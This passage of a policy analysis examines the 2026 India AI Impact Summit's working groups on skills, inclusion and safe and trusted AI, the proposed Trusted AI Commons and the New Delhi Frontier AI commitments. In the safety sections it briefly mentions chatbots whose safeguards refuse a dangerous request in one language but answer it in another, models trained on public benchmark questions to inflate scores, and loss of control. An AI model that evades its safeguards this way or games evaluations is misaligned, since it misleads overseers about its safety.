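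Most of these concerns were already in the issue note of November 6, except dependence on outside platforms, which the secretariat had raised only indirectly, as a risk of concentration. So the members either agreed with India's diagnosis from the start or had influenced it in the consultations earlier that year. Garg's account fits the second explanation better. But "bottom-up" describes how the group collected concerns better than it describes the whole procedure, in which one government wrote the first text and led every group.

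### What "over 100 countries" means

In February the Press Information Bureau announced that more than 100 countries had engaged through the working groups. It didn't list the countries in the announcement or explain how it had counted them. "Engaged" could mean that a country received an invitation, joined one 90-minute call, sent written comments or helped to draft a document, and these are very different levels of influence.

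The same figure appears elsewhere with other meanings. IDRC wrote that more than 100 countries had been invited to the summit, and the Indian government later counted delegations from more than 100 countries at the event. A figure for invitations may have been reused as a figure for participation.

Still, the claim could be true in a modest sense. If all seven groups were about as large as Garg's, they would have had a little over 200 places in total, enough for a hundred countries to join two groups each on average. But only one group's size has been published, so this estimate shows only that the number is plausible.

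Taking part in the working groups also didn't commit a country to endorsing the result. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Nigeria, one of the two partners in the inclusion group, isn't among them.

Governments with money and diplomats had other ways to make their views known. AFD (2026), the French development agency, proposed an event in Paris in January to "align perspectives" and prepare the economic group for New Delhi. France had no formal role in leading that group. AFD justified the event by citing its work on AI with African countries, India's ambitions in Africa and a coming Africa–France summit in Nairobi. African governments might well have benefited, but France chose the event's setting and purpose.

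### Companies, civil society and the drafts

The Mainstream described the groups as bringing together government, industry, academia and civil society, a wider membership than the one in the November 6 circular. Much of the difference comes from the in-person meetings, which companies and civil society mostly attended as guests, often in sessions open to the public.

In Chennai, the *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, scheduled two public panels in an auditorium. Meanwhile, groups of about 20 people would meet in closed sessions in another hall, with others joining by video. Six of the eleven panelists on the provisional list came from companies or an industry body, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers of the most advanced AI. Two came from policy research groups, the Centre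 for Communication Governance and Digital Futures Lab. The rest were academics and an official from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The day covered two subjects, a shared collection of AI safety tools and AI governance. The public panel on safety tools took place in the morning, before the closed discussion in the afternoon, so members of the working group could have used what the panelists said. The closed discussion on governance finished before lunch and the public panel began afterward, too late to influence that discussion. CeRAI didn't list who would sit in the closed sessions, so some of the panelists may also have taken part in them.

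Invited experts had another opportunity to contribute at the Carnegie India meeting in New Delhi on December 10 and 11. More than 200 people took part in its closed sessions, and over 1,200 attended the public ones in person or online. Carnegie India hoped the discussions would help inform the groups' "zero drafts", the first versions of texts that governments then negotiate. The second day coincided with the Chennai meeting.

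The general public could comment through a form on IndiaAI's website, which accepted up to 2,000 characters for each group. The same pages listed the group's objectives and meeting dates, but not draft text or other people's suggestions. This made the process less open than it had been in June, when MyGov let anyone read what others had proposed for a summit that had no agreed subjects yet. By the winter there were documents to influence, but outsiders had to send their comments without seeing them.

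The organizers had advertised an unusually consultative summit, but they published neither the drafts nor a summary of the comments and replies, so contributors couldn't tell whether their comments had made any difference. There is a reasonable case for drafting in private, since governments compromise more easily when nobody is watching each change of position, and most diplomatic texts are written this way. But the organizers could have published a summary without exposing any government's negotiating position.

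Switzerland, the next host, has started to discuss the problem. Its Federal Office of Communications joined more than 65 people at an online workshop on participation in the summits, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. The Initiative, which works with companies and civil society on human rights in technology, organized the workshop with the Centre for Communication Governance. They had planned to hold it in person at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Zambia. The Swiss officials said the format, date and scope of the 2027 summit were still open and that they were working out how to make it inclusive.

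## Skills and inclusion: two working groups under "people"

The human capital group dealt with job losses, reskilling and AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of what AI can do and where it goes wrong. Workers had a lot at stake, but the organizers gave them little visible part in the discussion. *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), IndiaAI, Government of Assam* (2026), a Press Information Bureau release from the first day of the group's meeting in Guwahati, lists eleven panelists, none of them as a trade union representative. They came from MeitY, universities, research and education organizations, and companies such as Salesforce and the outsourcing firm eClerx.

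### Job losses and the Guwahati meeting

In January 2026 the Press Information Bureau described the group's aim as "an equitable AI reskilling ecosystem". By February its officials were also promising "smooth workforce transitions". Both phrases present job disruption mainly as a skills shortage that governments can fix with training. Some speakers in Guwahati on January 5 thought the problem was bigger than a skills shortage.

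Syedain Abbasi, a senior official in the state government of Assam, argued that AI differs from earlier waves of technology because it increasingly works as an autonomous agent. Abbasi warned that control of AI by a few global companies could threaten India's outsourcing-based model of employment. Many Indians write software or handle customer service for foreign clients, and retraining them won't help much if the clients stop buying the work. Abbasi called for Indian computing power and for training suited to people's different levels of education. K. S. Gopinath Narayan, another Assam official, wanted governments to favour augmentation, where a tool helps workers do more, over automation, where it replaces them.

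Gautam Barua, a former director of the host institute, IIT Guwahati, described how augmentation might work on a large scale. Universities have traditionally trained individual experts. Barua suggested that AI tools built for particular fields could raise the competence of far more people. These tools could give a village clinic or a small firm skills it can't afford to hire, but they could push down the pay of people who have those skills now. Barua's speech also covered social protection for workers who lose out to automation.

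A panel on women's employment discussed the automation of entry-level jobs, widening wage gaps, biased data and unequal access to AI training. Automating entry-level jobs could do lasting damage, because people who never get a junior job have no route to a senior one. The organizers had based the whole meeting on treating AI as a public utility, according to Northeast Herald's *Big AI decisions incoming*. "Public utility" normally suggests public ownership or regulated prices, but the declaration includes neither.

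### The skilling principles and the workforce playbook

The work on human capital led to two documents, guiding principles for skilling and reskilling and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsing governments "take note of" both, diplomatic wording that acknowledges a document without adopting it. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organizers' list of results, includes the principles but not the playbook.

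The participants also listed the kinds of training they thought countries needed. The table lists each kind and what a government would do in practice. The examples come from the Press Information Bureau and from Digital Watch's *From India to the Global South* (2026), a record of a summit session that Meta organized with the 1M1B Foundation, a nonprofit. They illustrate each measure and aren't results of the summit.

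| Measure in the declaration | What a government would do | Indian example |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | Pay for degrees and research training | Support for 500 doctoral, 5,000 postgraduate and 8,000 undergraduate students |
| Education | Teach AI in schools and prepare teachers for it | AI lessons in the national school board's curriculum |
| Workforce development | Find out which skills employers need and train people in them | A scheme by Meta, IndiaAI and others to train 100,000 young people in generative AI |
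| Training of public officials | Teach civil servants to use and supervise AI | A Karnataka official's proposal to move staff between government, universities and industry |
| Public awareness and AI literacy | Teach people to use AI and recognize its mistakes | YUVAi, which teaches students practical AI skills |
| Vocational training | Modernize colleges and hire instructors with recent industry experience | PM Setu, a 600-billion-rupee plan to upgrade training institutes in clusters of five |

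The declaration has no targets, budget or reporting duty for any of these measures, so a government could follow it by doing a great deal or very little. It also doesn't settle who should pay. In September, the G20 (2026) included "employer-paid training" in its AI Prosperity Objectives. Those are also only objectives, but they assign part of the cost to employers.

### The OECD's part, and a guide to the method

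The OECD promised the group practical help with three tasks: identifying the skills a country needs, closing gaps in training, and monitoring the results over time. AVPN's *AI for All Workforce Skilling Policy Toolkit* (2026) illustrates what these tasks involve. AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, wrote it with the consultancy Access Partnership, and the OECD was one of 15 contributing organizations. The toolkit is separate from the summit's playbook, but it covers the same three tasks and adds a national plan.

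The method starts with work activities rather than whole jobs. Analysts estimate how much AI will affect each activity, link each skill to at most three activities, and then assign the skills to economic sectors. AVPN did this for 160 skills. It calls a skill "transitional" if AI is making it less important, "enabling" if people will still need it, and "emerging" if it is new, such as auditing AI systems.

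In livestock farming, for example, sensors and video analysis can take over much of the work of monitoring animals' health, so AVPN counts that skill as transitional. Somebody still has to check the data and interpret the system's output, so AVPN counts process monitoring as enabling. A government would then compare its existing courses with the skills that farms will need, divide the work between ministries, colleges and employers, and track the results with agreed indicators.

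This is a sensible way to decide which courses to fund, but a government can't use it to predict whether anybody will hire the people who take them. If a farm needs three workers where it used to need ten, better training may change which three keep their jobs without creating work for the other seven. The categories can also go out of date quickly. One participant in AVPN's consultations warned against a "rigid roadmap" because AI was changing the skills employers wanted so fast.

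Monitoring is the most neglected of the tasks. *India's AI skills ambition*, by the higher education company QS, urges India to look beyond enrolments and certificates and ask whether learners finished their course and can solve a real problem with what they learned. The organizers of the Meta scheme, for example, said they had trained about 15,000 people in two months, a pace that would take them to 100,000 in a little over a year, but this counts participants and doesn't show how the training affected their work. Even 100,000 would be small beside the more than 9 million people who work in technology and customer service in India, according to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025).

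### Will AI create more jobs than it destroys?

The organizers responded to fears of mass job losses. According to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, told the summit, "Do not expect a massive negative impact of AI on jobs." Krishnan expected AI to create many more roles. At the Meta session, the skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, compared AI with the internet, which displaced some work but brought small roadside restaurants new customers through delivery apps. Darren Farrant, who directs the UN's information centre for India and Bhutan, was less reassuring and called for solutions to large-scale job displacement.

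Krishnan may turn out to be right, but the Indian government's own advisers have been more cautious. In October 2025 NITI Aayog's chief executive, B. V. R. Subrahmanyam, wrote that India's choices now would determine whether its technology sector lost jobs by 2031 or created new ones. He backed a national "AI Talent Mission" to retrain workers on a huge scale. At the summit, the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, similarly said that AI's direction in India would depend on deliberate national choices, according to ThePrint's *It's skill or sink, say panellists at AI Impact Summit* (2026). The press office's February backgrounder mentioned the potential to create "millions of jobs" but not the risk of losing them.

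Forecasts of economic growth don't settle the matter either. OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann told the summit that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). Higher productivity means more output per hour of work. A company can use it to sell more and hire more people, or to produce the same amount with fewer people.

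Workers seem to fear the second outcome. An undated Indian presentation published by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, identifies insecurity about employment as the main source of anxiety about AI. Its example is chatbots that replace office staff in technology and customer service, the jobs Abbasi was worried about. This is evidence of how people feel, but it doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost. Better data may come from AI companies, which pledged at the summit that before the next one they would publish anonymized findings on how people use their systems, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Governments would still need to combine those findings with employment records to learn who lost a job.

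Labour specialists mostly accept the case for training but don't think it is enough. *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit of June 2026, includes a call for investment in skills, stronger social protection during job changes and respect for international labour standards. *Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation*, part of the OECD's AI principles, similarly asks governments to support displaced workers and to use "social dialogue", or talks between governments, employers and workers' representatives.

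The Paris summit, which India co-chaired, had gone further in this direction. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* refers to working conditions and social dialogue, and supports a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. Companies made firmer promises in the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), including to involve workers' representatives in decisions about AI, through collective bargaining among other means. The New Delhi declaration's passage on human capital covers only skills, although social protection came up in Guwahati.

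The narrower text is partly defensible. India has about 490 million informal workers, and many of them have no employer to pay for a course and no union to bargain for them. A street vendor or farm labourer may gain more from a public service that works in their language, which was a subject for the second group.

### Inclusion and the Hyderabad meeting

The inclusion group dealt with people whom AI systems serve badly. A model learns a language from large amounts of text or recorded speech, so it tends to do worse in languages with little of either. If an employer has mostly hired men, a system trained on its hiring records can learn to favor them. Some disabled users can't use an app that depends on sight or speech. The Press Information Bureau wanted systems to be inclusive "by design", because these faults are harder to correct once a service is running.

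Deccan Chronicle's *AI Meet Debates Inclusion at IIT-H* reports on the group's meeting in Hyderabad, officially dated Friday, January 16. Its Indian chair, Rajesh Aggarwal, called the country's digital public infrastructure a strong foundation, but warned that adding AI to it could increase inequality if the data or language was biased. His warning is a useful correction to the idea of AI as a "force multiplier", and it came from within the organizers' own process. The Swiss official Thomas Schneider also saw a real opportunity and an equally real risk of exclusion. Participants with field experience said that whether people used a system often depended on trust, accountability and work with local communities. The meeting ended with a closed session on recommendations for the summit.

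### A platform, an alliance and casebooks

The declaration replaced "inclusion" with "access" in its heading for this topic. Under that heading, governments took note of "the development of" a voluntary platform for sharing knowledge and practices, which suggests that the platform was still unfinished in February. IndiaAI lists an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI among the summit's results. The platform may be part of the alliance, but the declaration doesn't mention the alliance by name or commit anybody to fund it.

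A platform like this could save governments time. A ministry in Kenya could study how India built a voice service for farmers, copy its design and staffing, and learn from its early mistakes. It couldn't reuse the Indian-language models, which are the most expensive part, and would still need speech recordings and text in Kenyan languages. Sharing experience costs little and is worth doing, but it doesn't fix the shortage of data that causes much of the problem.

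Supporters see the alliance as a start. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist organization RSS, calls it an institutional anchor for a subject that more commercial discussions of AI could neglect. The article concedes that none of the summit's documents is binding, but describes them as necessary steps toward binding agreements. The human rights group Amnesty International was more critical. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), it pointed to governments' continued use of automated welfare systems and argued that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules and a way for people to seek redress. Amnesty has the better argument on welfare, since a person who wrongly loses a benefit needs someone obliged to restore it.

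Alanoca and Okolo make a related criticism of the event itself, writing that "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality". An alliance for inclusion would be more convincing if the groups it is meant to include had a say in running it.

The casebooks on gender and disability offered more practical material. UN Women helped with the gender casebook, which presents 23 AI projects, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. Casebooks favour projects that worked, so they are better for finding ideas than for judging how often such projects succeed.

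IndiaAI's list also includes *Human Flourishing with AI*, a title that suggests a broader interest in well-being. The declaration doesn't mention it or the listed documents on child safety and climate, so the 92 endorsers didn't even take note of them. Their listing shows that the organizers count them as results of the summit, but not that other governments support them.

### What the figures for BHASHINI and Kisan e-Mitra show

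India's best evidence that AI can widen access comes from services it already runs. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's language platform, BHASHINI, supports more than 36 languages in text and 22 in voice, with over 350 AI models. The bureau calls it "voice-first", but by these figures at least 14 of the text languages have no voice service and so offer little to people who can't read.

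Counting languages also hides the differences within them. At the Meta session, Buddha Chandrasekhar (Digital Watch spells the name Bhutachandra Shekhar), who heads the education translation project Anuvadini, said that people speak Hindi differently in Punjab, Bengal and Bihar. A platform that supports Hindi can still misinterpret many Hindi speakers. The project also turned to audio lessons after finding that painters and plumbers can't hold a manual while they work, a problem that a list of supported languages wouldn't reveal.

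Kisan e-Mitra, the farmers' chatbot, had answered more than 9.5 million queries by February 2026. That is about 16 months of queries at the current rate of about 20,000 a day, so the chatbot is more than a short-lived pilot.

But one farmer can send several queries. If each user had asked five questions on average, 9.5 million queries would mean 1.9 million people. The daily figure averages about 1,800 queries for each of the chatbot's 11 languages, but the real split could be very uneven, with most queries in Hindi and only a few in the smallest languages. Neither figure measures how many women use the service.

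The figures also don't show whether the answers helped. A farmer who gets a wrong answer and asks again three times counts four times, while one who learns why a payment stopped and gets it restored counts only once. Use could also rise because the payment scheme was having more problems. To show how well the chatbot works, the government would need to publish the share of correct answers in each language and the number of payment problems the chatbot solved.

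The chatbot's figures don't include people who never contact it. Arpita Kanjilal of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian nonprofit, writes that language, literacy, infrastructure, gender and social power affect who can use digital technology in the Global South. A survey of farmers entitled to the payments, including those without a phone, would show who is being left out.

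## The working group on safe and trusted AI

Unlike the groups on skills and inclusion, which dealt with who benefits from AI, the safe and trusted AI group dealt with how a government can tell whether a system is fit to use. Its subject ranged from biased welfare software to the severe dangers that the Bletchley Park summit had focused on.

### Governing AI with tools

IndiaAI summed up the group's approach as "Technology-Led Governance for All". It argued that governments had relied mainly on policy and compliance procedures, which can't match the scale and sophistication of modern AI without technical tools. Few developing countries have such tools. IndiaAI feared a "two-tiered" world in which only technologically advanced regions could oversee AI effectively, so it wanted the group to make the tools more widely available. It named seven kinds of tools. The table's examples are illustrations,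 not the group's projects.

| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment safety testing | Tries to provoke dangerous or faulty behavior before release | Checking whether a health chatbot recommends harmful doses |
| Algorithmic auditing | Examines a system's data, decisions and effects methodically | Reviewing a year of automated welfare refusals |
| Automated bias detection | Compares results or error rates between groups of people | Finding out whether a hiring tool rejects more qualified women than men |
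| Algorithmic transparency technologies | Trace which data or factors influenced a result | Explaining to a farmer why a bank's system refused a loan |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Allow analysis of data without exposing individual records | Training a diagnostic model on records that stay in separate hospitals |
| Machine unlearning | Removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch | Taking out a patient's records after consent ends |
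| Automated compliance monitoring | Checks a running system continuously against set rules | Alerting a regulator when AI-generated video lacks a required label |

Suppose a ministry wants to test welfare software before buying it. It first decides which errors matter most, such as refusing people who qualify. It then collects local test cases, runs the software on them and compares the error rates for different groups. Shared tools would make the testing and comparison much cheaper. But the ministry also needs access to the software from the seller, staff who understand the results, and the authority, under a contract or a law, to refuse a bad system or order changes.

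Researchers in the field see the tools similarly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of unsolved questions, defines the subject as technical analysis and tools "for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such tools help a regulator but don't replace one. IndiaAI's wording is compatible with this, since it objected to relying "solely" on regulation, which it thought could stifle innovation.

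The Indian government takes a similar approach at home. Its AI Governance Guidelines are "techno-legal", and their seven principles include "innovation over restraint", accountability and safety, according to LatestLY's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). During the summit, the health ministry announced BODH, a platform for testing medical AI before hospitals use it widely, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (2026). But India also uses binding rules where it sees an urgent harm. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, cites India's measures on deepfakes and child safety and describes the overall approach as light-touch coordination with "selective but strict regulation". The working group took only the light-touch coordination to other countries.

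### Ravindran and the Chennai conclave

The group's chair, computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras. He was due to open the group's main meeting, the conclave that the university hosted in Chennai on December 11, 2025. In its announcement, the Press Information Bureau said the group wanted to turn principles into practice through frameworks that were "scalable, enforceable" and suited to different countries, but nothing the group produced was enforceable.

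The organizers called the proposed collection of safety tools an "AI Safety Commons". CeRAI suggested it could hold datasets and benchmarks, software tools, examples of good practice and governance procedures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems.

The scheduled keynote speaker on this subject was Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks. He was a sensible choice, because much of a safety commons' work would be getting rival companies to agree on a common test. Yoichi Iida, Japan's co-chair, was to give the afternoon keynote, followed by a panel on governance.

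CeRAI described the session on the commons as exploring the "need and interest" in a repository, so the organizers were still asking whether countries wanted one about ten weeks before governments adopted the declaration. That left enough time to agree on a design but hardly enough to build anything.

### The Trusted AI Commons

By February the project had become the Trusted AI Commons, in line with a wider change from "safe" to "secure" in the summit's official language. The fullest account of its founding framework is *India AI Summit*, a commentary by Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR), an Indian think tank. The framework is based on the view that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI, but that many lack the money, technical help and institutions to apply them.

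The Commons would be an open, "federated" repository, which normally means that organizations keep their own material and a central service links it. It would include evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone could use the collection, but the framework gives priority to countries with few resources. They could choose individual tools, or adapt them to their own laws, without adopting a common set of rules.

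India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute the resources. CPPR mentions no budget and no procedure for checking what volunteers submit, and both are important for this kind of project. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once test questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it safer. Somebody has to keep replacing the questions, but volunteers may prefer to build something new.

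Twenty-two countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by February, according to CPPR. They included the group's co-chairs, Brazil and Japan, as well as Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nigeria also endorsed the framework, though it is not on the list of countries that endorsed the declaration. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, endorsed the declaration but not the framework, and has no stated commitment to the project. American companies and universities could still contribute, because contributions are voluntary.

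CPPR considers the Commons a real gain for countries such as Nigeria or Tanzania, which could use shared benchmarks to check whether software they plan to buy treats people fairly. But it warns that the project could remain a repository, with nobody required to audit the systems that governments and companies use. Skilled testers are also scarce. The Asia Group reports that fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. If the network trains people to run the tests, it could help the Commons as much as any new tool would.

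By December 2026, the Commons had shown no public sign of opening. IndiaAI lists a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" among the summit's results, but no working repository. The Asia Group says the Commons "will pool" tools and benchmarks, which is more accurate than the present tense used by Nadkarni and CPPR, who write as though governments could already use it. The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, which collects examples of useful AI for the economic growth group, did have a public website.

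### The guidance note and the child safety document

IndiaAI also lists a *Guidance Note on AI Governance* and *AI and Child Safety*. It doesn't assign either to a working group, but the guidance note probably came out of the Chennai discussion of governance, where CeRAI hoped to find "realistic roadmaps" for applying governance principles in the Global South. The note isn't binding, and a government with no AI regulator would still have to decide who should act on it.

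Both documents have had less attention than the Commons. The Asia Group and Nadkarni leave them out of their otherwise detailed lists of the summit's voluntary initiatives.

Technology-led governance can help protect children, but only partly. Image generators can turn an ordinary photograph of a child into sexual abuse material. A company can test whether its product will do this before releasing it, and block it if so. But an offender can download an open model and remove its safeguards, which the original developer's tests can't prevent. Police and courts have to deal with the offender, which is presumably why India made this one of its areas of stricter regulation.

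### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

AI companies made promises at the summit separately from the governments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he correctly introduces them as "two significant commitments" but then numbers four, because he divides the second into three overlapping parts.

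Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

Under the first commitment, companies will analyze how people use their AI systems and publish anonymized, aggregated findings. The Indian ministry wants the results to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second commitment, companies will improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

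The second commitment also bears on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Yoruba or Marathi. A chatbot could refuse a dangerous request in one language and answer it in another. If companies include such requests in their multilingual tests, they will find faults that English-only testing misses. But *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the commitment's aim as making models reliable and accessible, and a company could fulfil that by testing only whether its model's answers are useful.

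*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this commitment the first of its kind, credits it to years of research and advocacy, and notes that it is nonbinding. Jhalak Kakkar, a co-author, was on the provisional list of panelists in Chennai.

#### How anyone could check them

Under the first commitment, companies are due to publish their findings on usage by the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has published something, but judging whether the findings are representative will be much harder, because only the company has the underlying records and it chooses how to sort them. If it counts "writing" as one category, for example, outsiders can't tell how much was students' homework and how much was work that paid translators used to do.

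Outsiders can check the second more easily, because researchers can run their own tests in Swahili or Tamil on any publicly available model. But they can't easily compare the companies' own results. The companies keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so each can choose the languages and tests on which its model does well. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for standardized monitoring that would let governments, researchers and communities verify results. A shared list of languages and test questions would be a good start, and the Trusted AI Commons would be an obvious place to keep it.

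The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD developed the framework to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry department, describes the framework as a voluntary tool with targeted questions. Answering the questions puts a company's claims on record, so journalists and researchers can test them, but it does not amount to an audit.

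#### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

The companies' earlier promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, were about something quite different. At least seven companies signed both sets.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | 13 companies |
| Subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
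| What companies publish | A safety framework explaining how they judge and limit severe risks | Aggregated findings on usage |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The next summit, 2027, for the usage findings |
| When a company must stop | If it can't keep a model's risks below its own threshold | No such promise |
| Legal force | None | None |

The New Delhi commitments leave the Seoul ones in place, so the companies that signed both still have a public promise not to develop or release a model whose risks they can't control. But the summits had been the occasion for adding to that promise, and in New Delhi the companies didn't agree on common risk thresholds, for example, or on outside testing before release.

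Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. He hoped these promises about usage statistics would lead to binding international agreements by which governments protect their people.

### The dispute over severe risks

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, thought the summit had left out the most important subjects. He told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably correct or shut down an AI system. Brakel was a little unfair about child safety, since the organizers published a document on it, but he was right that the declaration left out all three subjects.

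The official texts support his view of the general trend. In an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Tejas Bharadwaj counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure, and Bharadwaj sees the proposed Commons as a sign that India remained committed to AI safety.

Brian Tse of the safety organization Concordia AI has divided the risks from frontier AI into four kinds, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*: misuse by malicious people, accidents and malfunctions, loss of control, and wider harm to society such as disruption of the job market. The Commons would help most with malfunctions, including biased decisions, and could help with some misuse. The human capital group dealt with jobs, but nothing in the safe and trusted AI group's known plans was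 specifically about loss of control.

At the same discussion, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said some risks need entirely new instruments because they could emerge quickly and on a large scale. The library doesn't meet that need, because it is voluntary and its steering group meets twice a year.

Supporters of the agenda have a different idea of what safety means for most countries. Nidhi Singh, who introduces the Carnegie India collection, argues that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and shouldn't have to wait for governments to settle questions of safety. She also wants to keep AI rules from locking in the advantage of the countries that already lead. For a government that will buy AI systems but never build a frontier model, a tool that detects a faulty benefits system prevents a harm that is happening now.

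Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, was surprised by how much delegates talked about cooperation and shared tools. She wrote that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the original safety summit. The comparison is fair about method, because governments at Bletchley also wanted common ways to evaluate AI. But they wanted them for the most dangerous models, while the emphasis in New Delhi was on everyday systems.

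CPPR agrees with much of the supporters' case but also reports Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits produce "techno-solutionist narratives", which treat political problems as technical ones. CPPR adds that the formal agenda paid little attention to the market power of a few companies. Better auditing tools won't help a government much if it depends on the company it is auditing.

The critics have the better argument on severe risks. Supporters are right that bias and faulty software are safety problems, and that poorer countries had too little help with them. But Kenya's government can test every AI system it buys, and the country can still suffer an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack carried out with a model built elsewhere. The organizers could have addressed those dangers alongside everyday harms. The summit brought together about a hundred countries, and it was a rare chance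 for those without frontier developers to ask for protection from severe risks.

The divide also isn't simply between rich and poor countries. In *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* (July 2025), the Indian columnist T. K. Arun warned that terrorists could use AI for mass killing, and added that India would need cutting-edge models of its own to have a serious voice in talks on limiting AI. A month before the summit, *India's AI Gambit* (2026), a strategy report from NatStrat in New Delhi, urged the government to expand "AI for All" to include sovereignty, science and security. The strongest resistance to international oversight came from a rich country, the United States. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, rejected centralized governance of AI in his summit address and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

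### Pacing AI, and India's own safety institute

The dispute became more pressing later in 2026, when people inside the leading companies began calling for AI development to slow down. Their calls made it harder to dismiss severe risk as an abstract worry of campaigners. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). All three companies had signed the New Delhi commitments, which include no requirements on this subject.

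Indian officials still put capacity first. In July Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance must preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. According to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he also said that the Global South must first close its "glaring capacity gaps" to take a meaningful part. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published on October 1, similarly thought that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India, which isn't yet advancing the frontier of AI. In August Urvashi Aneja, another of the panelists listed for Chennai, argued in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026) that India should show how AI can be useful to people instead of racing to build the most advanced model. She also wanted India to measure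 AI's impact properly and manage its dependence on others.

Other Indian commentators went beyond the working group's proposals, asking for law as well as tools. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article of September 18, urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for emerging economies. On October 4, experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) called for Indian rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

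Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 1, 2026) made the most specific demand. AI safety institutes, which are usually part of government, test models for risks and develop ways to measure those risks. The article warns that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

The idea was already more than two years old. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a national institute in August 2024, when safety was one of the seven pillars of the IndiaAI Mission. Carnegie expected companies to support an institute, because good testing could reduce the pressure for burdensome regulation. By December 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had described plans for the first such institute in the Global South, which could act as a bridge between developed and developing countries. The government announced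 an institute in January 2025, to be run as a network of universities and research bodies. A national newspaper still carried an urgent call for an institute 20 months later, which suggests that the network hadn't become the testing body its supporters wanted.

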